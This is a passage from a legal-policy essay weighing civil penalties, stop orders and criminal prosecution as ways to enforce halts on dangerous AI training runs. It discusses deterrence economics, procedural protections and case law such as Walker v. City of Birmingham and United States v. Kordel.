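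Shavell would use fines before imprisonment, because imprisonment uses up resources and a fine only transfers them. He thinks prison is necessary for ordinary crimes because the offenders often have little money and are hard to catch. A company with $20 billion in turnover and a data centre visible from the road can pay a large fine and is easy to catch, which makes a fairly strong economic case for starting with civil tools. The case would be weaker against a secret training run by a shell company with no assets.

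Acting early also means punishing more people. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski found in a simple model that punishing acts can deter as well as punishing harms, but catches more offenders. If 100 developers each ran a 1 percent risk, a law based on harm would punish about one of them, while a law based on acts could punish all 100, most of whom would never have hurt anyone. This is easier to accept if the punishment is a fine rather than prison.

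Shavell also suggested paying insiders to report violations, since they often know about them first. That would suit AI well, because the invented case depends entirely on one employee. But a reward might also encourage exaggerated reports, which is another reason to inspect before stopping a run.

### What criminal law does better

The main advantage of criminal enforcement may be that it reaches the people who make the decisions. Suppose an executive owns 0.1 percent of the company and will get a $20 million bonus if a training run finishes on time. A $100 million civil penalty against the company would cost the executive about $100,000 through the shares. Even a personal penalty may not hurt much if the company is allowed to reimburse it. But the company can't serve the executive's prison sentence, so a 10 percent chance of five years in prison might well change the decision.

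Civil law can partly match the deterrent effect of prison. Courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies, and an AI statute could allow similar bans or forbid companies from reimbursing personal penalties. These measures would worry most executives, though probably less than prison would.

Criminal law doesn't always require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to. His fines came to $250. A legislature could impose the same responsibility on AI executives, but a long sentence is harder to justify when the proof of fault is weaker.

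Prosecutors also have better ways of finding hidden evidence. They can get warrants to search offices without warning and, for some crimes, to tap phones. A civil agency usually has to ask the company for evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Department of Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives. A dishonest company could use that notice to hide evidence. The gap is narrower for a licensed company, because the licence can require it to admit inspectors at any time.

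Criminal charges also carry public condemnation. The legal scholar Henry Hart argued in 1958 that the community's moral judgement distinguishes a crime more than the unpleasantness of the penalty does. Someone who believes that building a superintelligence would gamble with everyone's life may reasonably want the law to call it a crime, and may see a civil penalty of $20 million a day as merely the price of building it.

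Some evidence suggests that people do treat fines this way. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pickups at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When six of the centres introduced a fine, late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped it. Parents aren't much like AI executives, and the fine was tiny, though a $1 million penalty is also tiny for the invented company.

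### Whether civil labels remove protections

The civil route is faster partly because the accused has fewer rights, which is the central civil-liberties objection to it. If a legislature can impose a ruinous penalty and call it civil, the state gets most of the benefit of a conviction without having to meet the requirements of a criminal trial.

Kenneth Mann's *Punitive Civil Sanctions* (1992) describes a middle ground between civil and criminal law, in which the state punishes people through civil procedure. Mann wanted more of these sanctions and a smaller criminal law, but he thought the sanctions needed their own procedural protections. On his view, a $1.4 billion penalty for defying a stop order should probably require more procedure than an ordinary lawsuit, even if less than a murder trial.

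Carol Steiker's *The Limits of the Preventive State* (1998) argues that lawyers have spent centuries working out limits on the state's power to punish and much less time on its power to prevent. Courts tend to ask whether a measure is really punishment. If they decide it isn't, many of the usual protections no longer apply, even though the measure may be just as unpleasant.

One reply is that a pause is not punishment. It doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, the company keeps its saved model, and the pause ends when the company installs the safeguard. The protections of criminal law exist mainly because the state can take away a person's freedom and good name, which a 14-day pause does not do.

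This reply is right about a short pause, but courts have accepted similar reasoning for much harsher measures. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court held that jailing dangerous defendants before trial was regulation, not punishment. Calling a measure "preventive" therefore doesn't settle how much protection someone deserves.

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner took a more useful approach in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accepted that the state has a duty to prevent serious harm, but argued that preventive measures need their own justification and safeguards. For AI, that would mean considering how much an order harms the developer. A two-week pause might need only reasonable grounds and a prompt hearing. Deletion, or a halt long enough to bankrupt a start-up, should require clear and convincing evidence even though nobody would go to prison.

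### Making defiance the crime

A legislature can combine civil and criminal enforcement by requiring a civil order first and allowing prosecution only of those who defy it. This removes the hardest part of an attempt case, as criminal contempt does when a company defies an injunction. Once prosecutors had shown that an executive knew about the order, electricity records might be almost enough to prove that the training run continued.

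The order also gives people fair warning. By naming a specific run, it removes any doubt an executive had about whether that run is dangerous or over a threshold.

Recent proposals differ on whether to add a criminal penalty. The FRONTIER Act would make wilful violations a crime, while the AI Kill Switch Act relies on daily civil penalties and lawsuits. An earlier draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which no legislature has passed, combined permits, emergency powers, and civil and criminal liability, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

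Britain has tested civil orders backed by criminal penalties on a large scale, with mixed results. From 1999, courts in England and Wales could issue anti-social behaviour orders, which were civil orders banning people from specified conduct. Anyone who broke one faced up to five years in prison. More than half of the people who received one broke it. Some went to prison for begging in breach of an order, although Parliament had abolished prison sentences for begging itself in 1982.

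An AI law could produce the same oddity. A company that left a section out of its safety framework might owe $1 million, but an executive who defied an order to stop training, issued because of that omission, could go to prison. It would help to limit criminal liability to defying orders that address a serious danger, and to set a low maximum sentence for defying a short provisional order.

The House of Lords reduced the unfairness of the British orders in 2002. It held that the proceedings were civil but that courts should apply the criminal standard of proof to the alleged misconduct. That standard might suit a permanent ban, but it wouldn't suit an emergency order to halt a training run, because the authorities could rarely meet it in a few days.

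Legislators must also decide what happens if the original order was wrong. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of an injunction. The Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) because they had not challenged the injunction in court before disobeying it. Two years later the Court reversed the conviction of one of those leaders, Fred Shuttlesworth, under the city's parade law because the law gave officials too much power to refuse permission to march.

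The rule in *Walker* is harsh, but an AI law may need something like it. If executives could defend themselves by showing years later that the order was mistaken, a company confident of doing so would finish the training run despite the order. A fair version would require obedience only if the company could get a judge's decision within days, and would entitle it to compensation if the order turned out to be unreasonable.

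### Running civil and criminal cases together

The government can pursue both routes at once, but each can interfere with the other. The worst problem is that people stop talking. An inspector may need the lead engineer to explain whether the shutdown switch works. If prosecutors are considering an attempt charge, the engineer's lawyer will probably advise silence, which the Fifth Amendment protects. A civil judge may hold that silence against a party to the case, but the inspector still won't have the engineer's explanation.

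A company has no right against self-incrimination and must hand over its records. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), it must also appoint someone who can answer written questions without incriminating himself, but this is slower than speaking to the engineer who built the switch. Congress could speed this up by barring prosecutors from using an employee's answers to a safety inspector against that employee, except in a case about lying, though this would make some guilty people harder to convict.

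*Kordel* also dealt with officials who use a civil case to collect evidence for a criminal one. The Court upheld the convictions, but suggested that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution or had hidden its plans to prosecute. An AI agency should therefore be able to show that it inspected the run to make it safe.

Evidence moves less easily from a criminal case to a civil one. Grand jury proceedings are secret, and in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) the Supreme Court held that government lawyers handling a civil case need a court's permission to see the material. If prosecutors obtained the company's internal emails through a grand jury on day 40, the lawyers seeking an injunction might not be able to use them for weeks. Inspectors who obtained the same emails first could generally give them to prosecutors.

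A judge may also put the civil case on hold until the criminal one ends, so that defendants don't have to reveal their defence early. That is reasonable for a penalty, which can wait. But a request to stop the run could come too late, because the criminal trial could easily take a year and the company needs only 70 days to finish it. The government should ask for the injunction first, and ask the judge to keep it in force if the rest of the civil case is delayed.
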